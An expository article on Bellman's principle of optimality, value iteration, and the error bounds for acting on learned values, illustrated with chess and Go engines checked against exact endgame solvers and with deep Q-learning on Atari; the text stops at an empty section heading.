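# Bellman's principle of optimality and the limits of planning with learned values

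## What the principle of optimality says and what it assumes

Bellman's principle of optimality applies to problems that require a series of decisions, such as how much stock to order each month or which move to play next in a game. According to the principle, every later part of a best plan is also a best plan for the situation in which that part begins. If the quickest route from Lisbon to Paris runs through Madrid, the part after Madrid must be the quickest route from Madrid to Paris, because any quicker one would shorten the whole trip. The mathematician Richard Bellman stated the principle in the early 1950s and built the method of dynamic programming on it. Economists and engineers use this method to plan investments and control machines, and it also underlies much of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn to act from rewards.

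The principle lets an agent, meaning whoever or whatever makes the decisions, choose one action at a time without working out the whole future. If the agent knows how much each situation it might reach next is worth, it can take the action with the best combination of immediate reward and later worth. In a small problem, a computer can calculate these worths exactly. In a large one, a program has to estimate them from experience, and the estimates will be somewhat wrong. Some of these errors are harmless, but others make the agent choose the wrong action at every step.

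### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, a description of the situation that contains everything needed to predict what follows from each action. The agent picks an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly zero or negative) and moves to a new state, often partly by chance. A model predicts the next state and reward, given a state and an action.

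The return is the total reward from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A discount factor closer to 1 gives distant rewards more weight.

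A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value function V of a policy gives the expected return from each state under that policy, and V* is the value function for optimal behaviour. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q* is the action value when all later actions are optimal. An agent with a table of Q* could act optimally by looking up its current state and taking the action with the highest value. An agent with V* also needs a model to work out where each action leads.

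### Bellman's argument

Bellman began studying multistage decision processes in the summer of 1949, while he was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. His colleague Ed Paxson had suggested the subject. A year later Bellman named his approach "dynamic programming", where "programming" meant planning or scheduling. In his recollection, which Dreyfus reprints in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (2002), the Secretary of Defense hated the word "research", so Bellman chose a name he thought nobody could object to.

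In a 1953 lecture to mathematicians, published as *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), Bellman began with the obvious way to solve a multistage decision problem, which is to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and take the best. The list soon becomes too long, since ten possible actions at each of 20 stages give 10²⁰ sequences. When chance plays a part, a fixed sequence is also the wrong thing to look for, because the best third decision depends on how the first two turned out.

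Bellman argued that a decision-maker does not need to know today what to do at stage 17, only a rule that gives the right decision for whatever state the process is in. The principle of optimality describes such a rule. Whatever the first state and first decisions, the remaining decisions "must constitute an optimal policy with regard to the state" to which the first ones have led. Otherwise, the agent could improve the whole plan by replacing the remaining decisions with better ones. When the RAND mathematician Oliver Gross objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman answered that it was "not even precise", and that a good principle should guide the intuition.

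A puzzle in Bellman's *Some Aspects of the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1955) shows the saving without any chance or discounting. The task is to split a quantity a into n parts so that the product of the parts is as large as possible. As a single decision, this is a search over n numbers at once. As a sequence, it begins with the choice of one part, x. Whatever x is, the other n − 1 parts must then make the largest product that the remaining a − x allows. If fₙ(a) stands for the best product, then

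fₙ(a) = max over x of { x · fₙ₋₁(a − x) },

and each step is a search over one number. The trick works because the leftover problem has the same form as the original, with a smaller quantity and fewer parts. Bellman thought this sameness from stage to stage essential, and held that dynamic programming could treat only processes that have it.

### The Bellman equations

For a Markov decision process the same reasoning gives an equation for the optimal value of every state:

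V*(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) }

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value of a state is the best available total of immediate reward and discounted value of what follows. The action values obey a matching equation, in which the maximum moves inside the sum:

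Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)

The optimal state value V* and the optimal action value Q* are related by V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a). A similar equation holds for the values of any fixed policy, optimal or not, with the policy's own action in place of the maximum.

The unknown in these equations is a function that appears on both sides, so the values of all the states must be consistent with one another. Bellman pointed out that any optimal policy determines V*, and that V* determines all the optimal policies. In practice, people want the policy. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 stages, a computer working backwards from the last stage must evaluate 200,000 combinations of stage, state and action, whereas a full list of plans has 10²⁰ entries.

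### Two gold mines and one fragile machine

Bellman's favourite illustration was a gold-mining problem, whose equation had first come up at RAND in "multi-strike analysis". A miner has two turns, one machine and two mines, A and B, each holding 100 units of gold. In mine A, the machine has a 0.9 probability of extracting 20% of the gold and staying intact. In mine B, it has a 0.6 probability of extracting 50% and staying intact. If it fails in either mine, it extracts nothing and breaks permanently. There is no discounting, so gold counts equally on either turn.

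Mine B has the larger immediate gain, an expected 30 units against 18. To see whether it is the better start, the miner works backwards:

- After a successful turn in A, the mines hold 80 and 100. The best last turn is in B, worth 0.6 × 50 = 30.
- After a successful turn in B, the mines hold 100 and 50. The best last turn is in A, worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 (B would give 15).
- Starting with A is therefore worth 0.9 × (20 + 30) = 45.
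- Starting with B is worth 0.6 × (50 + 18) = 40.8.

The miner should start with A. The advantage comes from the machine, which is more likely to survive for the second turn.

Now suppose that the miner overvalues the state after B at 28 instead of 18 and has everything else right. B then appears to be worth 0.6 × (50 + 28) = 46.8, more than A's 45, so the miner starts with B. B still yields only 40.8 on average, which is 6 less than the miner expected and 4.2 less than A would have yielded. B appears better than A only when the estimate exceeds 25, so an overestimate of 5 would not have changed the choice, and neither would any underestimate of that state.

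For a process that runs until the machine breaks, there is a general rule. Let mine A hold x and yield a fraction r with probability p, and let mine B hold y and yield a fraction s with probability q. Compare A-then-B with B-then-A. Both orders leave the same gold behind, and the machine survives both with the same probability pq, so everything after the second turn cancels. What remains is prx + pqsy for A first and qsy + pqrx for B first. A first is better when

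prx / (1 − p) > qsy / (1 − q).

Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, derived the rule by this swap. Each side of the rule is a mine's expected yield divided by the probability that the machine breaks there, which gives 18/0.1 = 180 for A and 30/0.4 = 75 for B. (In the 1954 and 1955 texts Bellman printed the denominators as 1 − r and 1 − s, apparently by mistake, since they give 22.5 for A and 60 for B and so lead to the wrong choice.) The rule does not hold in every variant. With one turn left, the machine's survival no longer matters, so the miner should choose B for its expected yield of 30. The state must therefore include the number of turns left. Bellman and Lehman showed that beyond some number of remaining turns, the best choices are the same as in the unlimited process.

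### Value iteration

The two-turn problem has a last stage from which to work backwards. An endless process has none. Value iteration gets round this by starting from any guess V₀, such as zero everywhere, and applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it over and over:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) }

A backup updates one state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and a sweep backs up every state once.

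Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Suppose the current guess is wrong by at most d in any state. A backup averages the guesses for the next states, so the average is also wrong by at most d, and multiplying by γ reduces this to at most γd. The immediate rewards are the same for the guess and the truth, so they add no error. Taking the maximum over actions does not enlarge the error, because if no number in a list changes by more than γd, neither does the largest number. After k sweeps the largest error is at most γᵏ times the initial one, a bound given in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.9, the true value is 10 and the guesses are 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, with errors of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29.

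Convergence is slower when the discount factor γ is closer to 1, because distant rewards count for more. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its starting size takes at most 44 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and up to 459 when γ = 0.99. The gold mine problem has no discount factor, but the risk of a breakdown has the same effect. In Bellman and Lehman's proof, the largest probability of continuing, here 0.9, takes the place of γ.

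The factor γ is only an upper bound on the fraction of the error that remains after each sweep, and decisions can become good well before the values are accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a problem in which an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The errors fall faster than the bound requires. The greedy policy, which takes whatever action looks best one step ahead according to the current values, is optimal from the second sweep on, while the values are still far from correct. An agent can therefore act well on inaccurate values as long as they rank the actions correctly.

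Policy iteration uses this. It starts from a policy, computes that policy's values, switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to them, and repeats until nothing changes. Bellman had already suggested in 1954 that approximating the policy might be wiser than approximating the values, because each round gives a result at least as good as the one before.

### What wrong values can cost

Value iteration run to the end gives exact values, and greedy action on exact values is optimal. Learned values stay wrong by some amount. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, sharpened an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas on how much this can cost. If an estimate is within ε of V* in every state, and the agent acts greedily on it with a correct model, then the agent's expected return from any state falls short of the optimum by at most

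2γε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98, or 198 times the error in the values.

In the proof, L is the loss at the state where the greedy policy loses the most. The greedy action there has an estimated value at least as high as the optimal action's. The estimate can overrate the greedy action by at most γε and underrate the optimal action by at most γε, so a single wrong choice loses at most 2γε. From the next state on, the agent follows the same greedy policy and loses at most L more, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

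The worst case can happen. Suppose an agent can either wait in its current state, for a reward of −0.0198 per step, or move to a second state, for a reward of 0, after which all rewards are 0. Both states have a true value of 0, because the agent can move at once. Suppose also that the estimated value is 0.01 too high for the first state and 0.01 too low for the second. With γ = 0.99, the estimated value of waiting is −0.0198 + 0.0099 = −0.0099, and the estimated value of moving is also −0.0099. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait forever, for a discounted return of −1.98. The loss is large because the agent repeats the same small mistake at every step.

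How much a loss of 1.98 matters depends on the scale of the rewards. If the agent can earn up to 1 per step, returns can reach 100 and the loss is at most 2% of that. If the only reward is a single 1 for reaching a goal, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. For errors of ε in the action values, the bound is slightly larger, 2ε/(1−γ), because those errors affect the choice of action immediately, not one step later. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives both versions. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same 2γε/(1−γ) bound for agents that weigh risk instead of maximising the average return.

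Singh and Yee's theorem starts from a good value estimate, and they knew of few guarantees that learning would produce one. A program can't measure ε directly without knowing V*, but it can measure δ, the largest change that one more sweep would make, and ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the bound divides by 1 − γ a second time, which for γ = 0.99 raises the factor from 198 to 19,800. Singh and Yee also warned that a small loss in return may hide complete failure at the task. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the goal is 50 steps away, then with γ = 0.9 the difference in return between going straight there and never arriving is about 0.005.

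### The conditions

The exchange argument behind the principle depends on several assumptions. Bellman openly discussed similar ones in passages that Dreyfus reprints. He wrote that classical control theory assumes one knows the effects of one's decisions, the objective, how long the process lasts and what to observe, and that none of these assumptions always holds in the real world.

The principle assumes that the state contains enough information to choose the right action. If two situations share a description but require different actions, no rule based on that description can be right in both. This problem is common when part of the world is hidden from the agent.

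The objective also has to decompose over time, so that improving the rest of a plan always improves the whole plan. Sums of rewards have this property, but some objectives don't. For example, a traveller might pay 5 for the first leg of a journey, then choose a second leg that costs 1 or one that costs 5, with the aim of minimizing the last digit of the total. The cheap second leg gives 5 + 1 = 6. The expensive one gives 5 + 5 = 10, whose last digit is 0, so the best journey takes the expensive leg. The principle fails here because a traveller who starts at the halfway point with nothing spent should take the cheap leg instead.

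Adding the running total to the state fixes this. "Halfway, with 5 spent" and "halfway, with nothing spent" are then different states with different best actions, and the principle holds again. Here the last digit of the total is enough, so each place on the map becomes ten states. The University of Illinois' notes on *graph layering* use the same method to find a route whose number of steps is a multiple of three. The state there is the current place plus a counter that cycles through 0, 1 and 2. Each such addition multiplies the number of states, and soon there are too many for a computer to list.

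Bellman and Lehman needed this repair for the gold mine itself. A miner who cares about some function of the total haul, say because the first hundred units pay off a debt and the rest are a luxury, has to consider how much gold has already been mined, so that amount becomes a third part of the state. They found that, for continuous functions, the miner can in general ignore this amount only when the function is linear or exponential. In Bellman's basic model of 1954, the agent maximises a function of the final state alone, so the state must include from the start anything that matters to the objective. On that reading, the last-digit tariff is a badly described problem, not a counterexample to the principle. Sniedovich (1986), in *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, similarly complained that later authors had misconstrued the principle by overlooking the special features of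 the model for which Bellman stated it.

The third condition is a known model. The Bellman equation contains the true rewards and probabilities, and errors in either cause errors in the values. Singh and Yee extended their bound to the case where the agent's estimates of the immediate rewards are also off by up to α, which raises the possible loss to (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, that is 3.98, about double the earlier figure. Errors in the transition probabilities are harder to limit, because they can make the agent plan for states that will never occur.

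Mathematicians have found further exceptions, which matter less in practice. Piunovskiy (2009), in *When Bellman's Principle Fails*, constructed examples with unlimited losses and gains. In one, the expected gain from a middle step is infinite, so the total is infinite whatever the agent does last, and a plan with an inferior last action still counts as optimal. This cannot happen when rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1. Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, described an optimal policy that takes a foolish action in a state that the process reaches with probability zero. The action does not change the expected total, but it contradicts a literal reading of the principle. Porteus recommended working from the optimality equations instead, which require a best action in every state.

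### Learning values and searching ahead

Without a model, or with too many states to sweep, an agent has to learn values from experience. The direct way is to add up the rewards that follow each visit to a state and average the totals. This is Monte Carlo learning, and as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it has to wait until enough of the later rewards have arrived. Bootstrapping avoids the wait by training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. After one step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the target for V(s) is r + γV(s′). The temporal-difference (TD) error is the target minus the current estimate, r + γV(s′) − V(s), and the program changes V(s) by a fraction of this error. If V(s) = 10, r = 1, γ = 0.9 and V(s′) = 12, the target is 11.8 and the TD error is 1.8, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises V(s) to 10.18. This update is a Bellman backup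 that uses one observed step instead of an average over all possible steps. The program can calculate the TD error but not the value error, which is the gap between an estimate and the true value. If V(s′) is too high by 5, the target for V(s) is too high by 4.5, and training V(s) towards that target will reduce the TD error to zero while both estimates remain too high.

Lookahead search does extra computation when the agent makes a decision. From the current state, the agent uses its model to expand possible futures some steps ahead, scores the last states with its value estimate, and backs those scores up to the present by the same rule of averaging over chance and maximising over actions. In the gold mine, one more step of search from the state after B would have replaced the false 28 with the correct 18, and the miner would have started with A. In general, searching k steps ahead is equivalent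 to k − 1 sweeps of value iteration followed by a greedy choice, so the bound on the loss falls to 2γᵏε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 the bound falls slowly, from 1.98 to about 1.81 after ten steps, and halving it takes 70. The number of possible futures also grows with every step, and with ten actions available at each step, a ten-step search has ten billion action sequences to consider. The bound also assumes a correct model, and a deeper search depends on a longer chain of that model's predictions.

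## Chess endgames, where exact values can be compared with learned ones

When only a few pieces are left on a chessboard, a computer can calculate the exact value of every position and store the results in a table. Researchers can then check a program's learned values, and the moves it chooses, against the table. Most problems have no such table, so nobody knows how large the value errors are or which ones matter.

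### Working backwards from checkmate

In 1965 Bellman published a short paper on chess and checkers, which Haworth (2020) reprints with *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*. Let f(p) be 1 if White wins from position p with best play on both sides, −1 if White loses and 0 for a draw. White wants f to be as large as possible and Black wants it as small as possible, so

f(p) = max over White's moves of min over Black's replies of f(p′),

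where p′ is the position after both moves. This is a Bellman equation with an opponent in place of chance, no rewards before the end and no discounting. By itself it does not determine the values. With two bare kings, f = 1 everywhere satisfies the equation just as well as f = 0, although neither side can win. Retrograde analysis finds the right solution by starting from the checkmates:

1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
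2. Mark every checkmate as lost in 0 plies for the side to move. (A ply is one move by one player.)
3. If some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, mark the current position as won, one ply further from mate.
4. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, mark the current position as lost, one ply further than the slowest of those wins.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new marks appear. All remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force mate.

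Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and White is to move. If the white king goes to c6, Black can move only to b8 or d8, and White then mates with the queen on b7 or d7, respectively. The computer works backward, marking the two mates as lost in 0 plies, the positions just before them as won in 1, the position after the king move as lost in 2 (both of Black's replies lose) and the first position as won in 3. Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the computer has to finish the tables for those sets first.

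Because chess has no discounting, a win in 3 plies and a win in 300 both have f = 1. A player who only avoids giving away the win could move a queen back and forth forever in a won position. The tables therefore also store a distance, such as the number of plies to mate or to the next winning capture. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a 2018 announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that White needs 1,034 plies to force a winning capture in the longest seven-piece ending. In a tournament that position is a draw, because a player can claim one after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move. Under this rule, the state must include the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move as well as the arrangement of the pieces.

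### The curse of dimensionality

Bellman considered the equation "useless computationally because of the dimensionality barrier" for chess as a whole. He proposed starting with endings that have only kings and pawns. King moves without a capture are reversible, while pawn moves and captures are not. For any fixed arrangement of pawns, the two kings can stand in at most 64² = 4,096 ways, few enough for a computer of the time to store. The computer could then solve one arrangement after another, beginning with those whose outcome is obvious because a pawn has just promoted or no pawns are left.

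Bellman predicted that computers would handle endings with other pieces within about ten years, and that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. Thomas Ströhlein computed tables for several three- and four-piece chess endings in a 1970 thesis. Checkers took until 2007 to solve, and the solution gives perfect play from the starting position but not from every position that bad moves can reach.

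The number of chess positions grows quickly with the number of pieces. Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* counts mirror images as one position. The storage figures are for Syzygy, a compact format.

| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
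| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1,500–2,000 TB (estimate) |

Adding a fourth piece multiplies the number of positions by 340, and adding an eighth still multiplies it by 90. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. A machine described by 12 quantities, each with 100 possible levels, has 10²⁴ states. Dynamic programming avoids listing every plan, but it still needs an entry for every state, which is impractical for a full game of chess with its 32 starting pieces.

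The seven-piece endgame tables are the largest complete set. They take up only about 0.35 bits per position, but Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man needed five months to generate them. By May 2026, de Man had written a program that could in principle generate the full eight-piece set, but storing the result was the main obstacle. Posting that month as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man wrote that the full set was unlikely to appear "anytime soon, if ever".

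A partial eight-piece set, Lichess' *Op1*, already covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither of these pawns can promote before a capture, and any capture leads to the finished seven-piece tables, so a computer can solve these positions without the rest of the eight-piece set. They make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those reached in real games.

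### A network and a search in place of the table

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a neural network instead of a table. Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, open-source programs for chess and the board game Go, follow the same design. For any position, the network gives two outputs. The policy output assigns each legal move a probability of being the best, and the value output v estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

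The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, describes the training. For each position, the program records the final result z and the share of its search that it spent on each move, π. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a penalty on large parameters, where p stands for the policy's probabilities and the sum runs over the moves. The first term pulls the value towards the final result. This is Monte Carlo learning, without bootstrapping. The second term pulls the policy towards the moves that the search favoured, so that the next search starts from a better guess.

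When the program has to move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each position until the path leaves the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Add the new position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** Run the network on it to get a value and a probability for each move. Older programs played random moves to the end of the game instead.
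4. **Backup.** Go back along the path, add 1 to each move's visit count and include the new value in its average. The sign changes at every ply, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

In the selection step, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

This is the usual form of the PUCT rule, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees". Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(s, a) is the policy's probability for that move, N(s) and N(s, a) are the visit counts of the position and the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high probability and few visits, so the search tries them early. As a move gets more visits, this term shrinks and the choice depends more on the average value. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the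 most visits.

Older chess programs back up the value of each player's best move, as the Bellman equation requires. Monte Carlo tree search instead backs up an average, as Plaat (2020) notes in *Learning to Play*. The average approaches the true value only if most visits go to the best moves for both sides and the network evaluates the resulting positions correctly.

### Leela Chess Zero against the tables

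*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compares Leela's moves with the tables in three- and four-piece endings. It uses only positions in which the legal moves lead to different results, about 54,000 with three pieces and 20.6 million with four. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that won slowly still counted as correct. Haque's thesis, which has the same title, added 830,716 positions from the five-piece ending of king, queen and rook against king and queen.

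| Share of positions with a mistake | No search | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces, weak network | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.56% | 0.39% |
| Four pieces, strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces, strong network | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

A simulation is one round of the four steps. Without search, the network plays its policy's top move. In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with it. In the four-piece endings, 400 simulations removed more than 98% of its mistakes. Training reduced mistakes even more than search did. The weak network, a version from early in training, made more mistakes with 1,600 simulations than the strong one made with none.

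Without search, the network made errors most often at distances from mate that few positions have, even when the mate was close. This may be because it had seen few such positions in training, although Haque and colleagues did not count the training positions. In the king and queen against king and rook ending, all the mistakes that remained after 400 simulations were in positions far from mate.

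### Wrong values and wrong moves

A win is worth 1 and a draw 0. A program that chooses moves by estimated value alone will prefer a drawing move to a winning one only if it underrates the winning move and overrates the drawing one by a total of more than 1. Smaller errors don't change which of the two it prefers.

In one position that Haque and colleagues analysed, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1 against a white king on a7 and queen on d3. Moving the black queen to g1 wins, and moving it to a1 draws. Leela's network valued the winning move at 0.348 and the drawing move at 0.007, against true values of 1 and 0. The errors of 0.65 and 0.01 total less than the difference between the true values, so the network still ranked the winning move higher. The policy gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 0.107 against 0.097, so without search Leela would have played it. The search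 corrected this within a few simulations. With c = 2, 25 visits to the position and one to each of these moves, the PUCT formula gives 0.83 for the winning move and 0.54 for the drawing one.

In another position, White has a king on c5 and a queen on g1 against a black king on a7 and queen on a8. Moving the white king to b5 wins and moving it to d6 draws, but the network valued these moves at 0.271 and 0.283. The errors of 0.73 and 0.28 add up to just over 1, the true difference between the two moves, and with 400 simulations Leela played the drawing move. The network greatly underrated the win in both positions, but only in this one was its value for the draw also high enough to change the move. The previous section's bound on greedy loss doesn't help here because it is infinite without discounting.

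Some of the error comes from the training target. The network learns to predict the results of games between two imperfect copies of the program, so its values approximate the outcome of the program's own play, not V*.

### When more search makes the move worse

With 800 simulations or more, Leela found the win in the second position, because the network judged the later positions more accurately than the first one. More search usually helped in this way, but Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy alone chose correctly and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all chose wrongly. Those 19 are about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations. The five-piece sample had 27 such positions among roughly 230 remaining mistakes.

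One example is a pawn race. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and White wins only by advancing the pawn to d4 at once. The policy narrowly favoured this move over a king move that draws, 0.356 to 0.348. In the main line both pawns become queens, and White then gives a series of checks, the last of which forces the black king off the first row and lets White capture the queen behind it. Until shortly before that point, about 15 plies into the line, the network rated the positions as close to a draw. The search therefore averaged many low values for the winning move and at first chose the king move. After about 2,200 simulations it reached the positions where the win is clear, and from 2,700 on it chose the winning move.

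The averaging delays such a correction. If a move has an average value of 0.1 after 1,000 visits and every further visit returns 0.99, the average reaches 0.2 only after 127 more visits.

Search can therefore do harm when the network's values are wrong in the same direction throughout a part of the tree, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. The policy may have learned the right move, but its influence fades as visit counts grow. In a five-piece position, Leela's search chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then preferred drawing moves until simulation 80,187, when it found another win. In the positions that Haque and colleagues studied in detail, enough search always corrected the mistake.

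### Stockfish and Leela compared

Stockfish, the other leading chess program, uses alpha-beta search, which calculates the best result for both players to a given depth and skips moves that cannot affect it. A small, fast network evaluates the positions where the search stops. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), tested both programs on 18.4 million won and drawn positions, including 1% samples of six five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. In four sets of positions where the two programs differed most, a search of 400 positions greatly reduced the mistakes of both, and Leela still made fewer.

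These figures do not show the programs at full strength. Sadmine and colleagues set both to an Elo rating of 2850, and at its lower-strength settings Stockfish sometimes picks weaker moves by design. Leela's network also made mistakes in 0.96% of the positions with a queen on each side, compared with 0.15% in the earlier study.

The most surprising errors were in positions where White could capture Black's last pawn. For example, with a white queen on h2 and a black pawn on b2, taking the pawn leaves Black with only a king, while a careless king move lets the pawn become a queen. In won positions with a queen and a rook against a single pawn, White could capture the pawn in 87% of the cases that Stockfish got wrong, but in only 57.5% of those it got right. A mistake was thus about five times as likely when the capture was available, which the study does not explain.

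### KataGo against an exact solver

Nobody can build endgame tables for Go, because players add stones to the board and the position does not become simpler. In some late positions, however, stones that are certain to survive divide the board into independent regions, so a solver can work out each region separately and combine the results into perfect play.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used such a solver to grade KataGo. The hardest test was a set of 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network chose a losing move 42% of the time without search and 26% of the time with a search of 100 visits. On versions of these problems with clearer borders between the regions, the error rates were 38% and 23%. On two easier sets, search reduced the error rate from 5.7% to 1.7% for 126 positions from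 perfectly played games, and from 0.4% to 0.3% for 371 positions derived from one of the problems.

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. The weak network's results improved steadily, but the strong network's improved at first and then got worse. In one problem with four winning moves, KataGo first chose one of them after 1,600 visits, then later switched to a losing move. It gave the losing moves high winning chances throughout, so the search had little basis for distinguishing them from the winning moves.

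In another problem the only winning move is K1, to which the policy gave a probability of 10%. KataGo switched between three losing moves as the search grew, and still had not chosen K1 after 200,000 visits. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that its estimated winning chance stayed at about 30–34%, although White's true chance with perfect play is 100%. Husna and Müller found that KataGo had trouble with long corridors whose moves have similar values, and often chose a simple capture worth slightly less, a small error that loses the game when the margin is half a point.

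### From single moves to whole games

A game gives a program many chances to make a mistake, so a program that rarely errs on any one move can still lose many games. KataGo also played against the solver from won positions in the 126-position set, using 500 visits per move. It won 90.8% of these games, even though it had chosen a correct move in 98.3% of the positions with only 100 visits. If KataGo had an independent 1.7% risk of a losing mistake on each move, it would lose about 10% of games within six moves. The solver only had to play correctly and wait for a mistake, unlike the adversaries that other researchers have trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses.

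The gap was much wider in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), where a language model wrote every parameter of a game-playing network from the rules, without training it. Garrido Merchán checked the networks for two chess endgames against tables from retrograde analysis. They succeeded in 84.9% and 100% of tests that needed only an immediate tactic, but in 0.57% and 9.13% of full games. A player with the same evaluation and two plies of search beat the networks every time. The only networks that played these endgames perfectly contained one entry for every position, as a lookup table does.

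## Q-learning on Atari games: value estimates that diverge or run too high

The value networks of AlphaZero and Leela learn from the final results of games. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, bootstraps instead, so an error in one estimate can enter the training target of another. It needs no model. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, and the program then updates one action value:

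Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression in square brackets is the TD error for action values, and each update moves the estimate by a fraction α of that error, where α is the step size.

The target is calculated as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in s′, even if it actually takes another. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, so the agent can explore by taking some actions at random and still learn the values of greedy play. If the program keeps a table with one entry for every state-action pair, visits every pair often enough and gradually reduces the step size, its estimates converge to Q*.

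### The deep Q-network

An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table of values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a neural network called the deep Q-network (DQN). Its input is the last four frames of the game, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. It outputs one estimated value for each of up to 18 joystick actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared TD error, treating the target as a fixed number.

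DQN stores its recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would be inefficient. It would also risk feedback, since the current parameters determine what the agent does and so which data it sees next. Random sampling averages over many past versions of the policy, which makes training smoother. Older parameters produced the stored steps, so the learning method has to be off-policy, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning.

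A 2015 version of DQN added a target network, an older copy of the main network (the online network) that the program uses only to compute targets. Until the program makes a new copy, the targets stay fixed while training moves the online network's estimates towards them.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) list the usual settings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. The buffer holds a million steps, and the program trains on 32 of them every four steps and updates the target network every 10,000. The discount factor is 0.99 and rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, so no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Training on one game takes 200 million frames, which is about a week on one graphics processor.

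To compare scores across games, researchers use a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. DQN used the same settings for all 49 games and had a median score of 93.5%. It scored 1,327% in Breakout and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

### Two states and one weight

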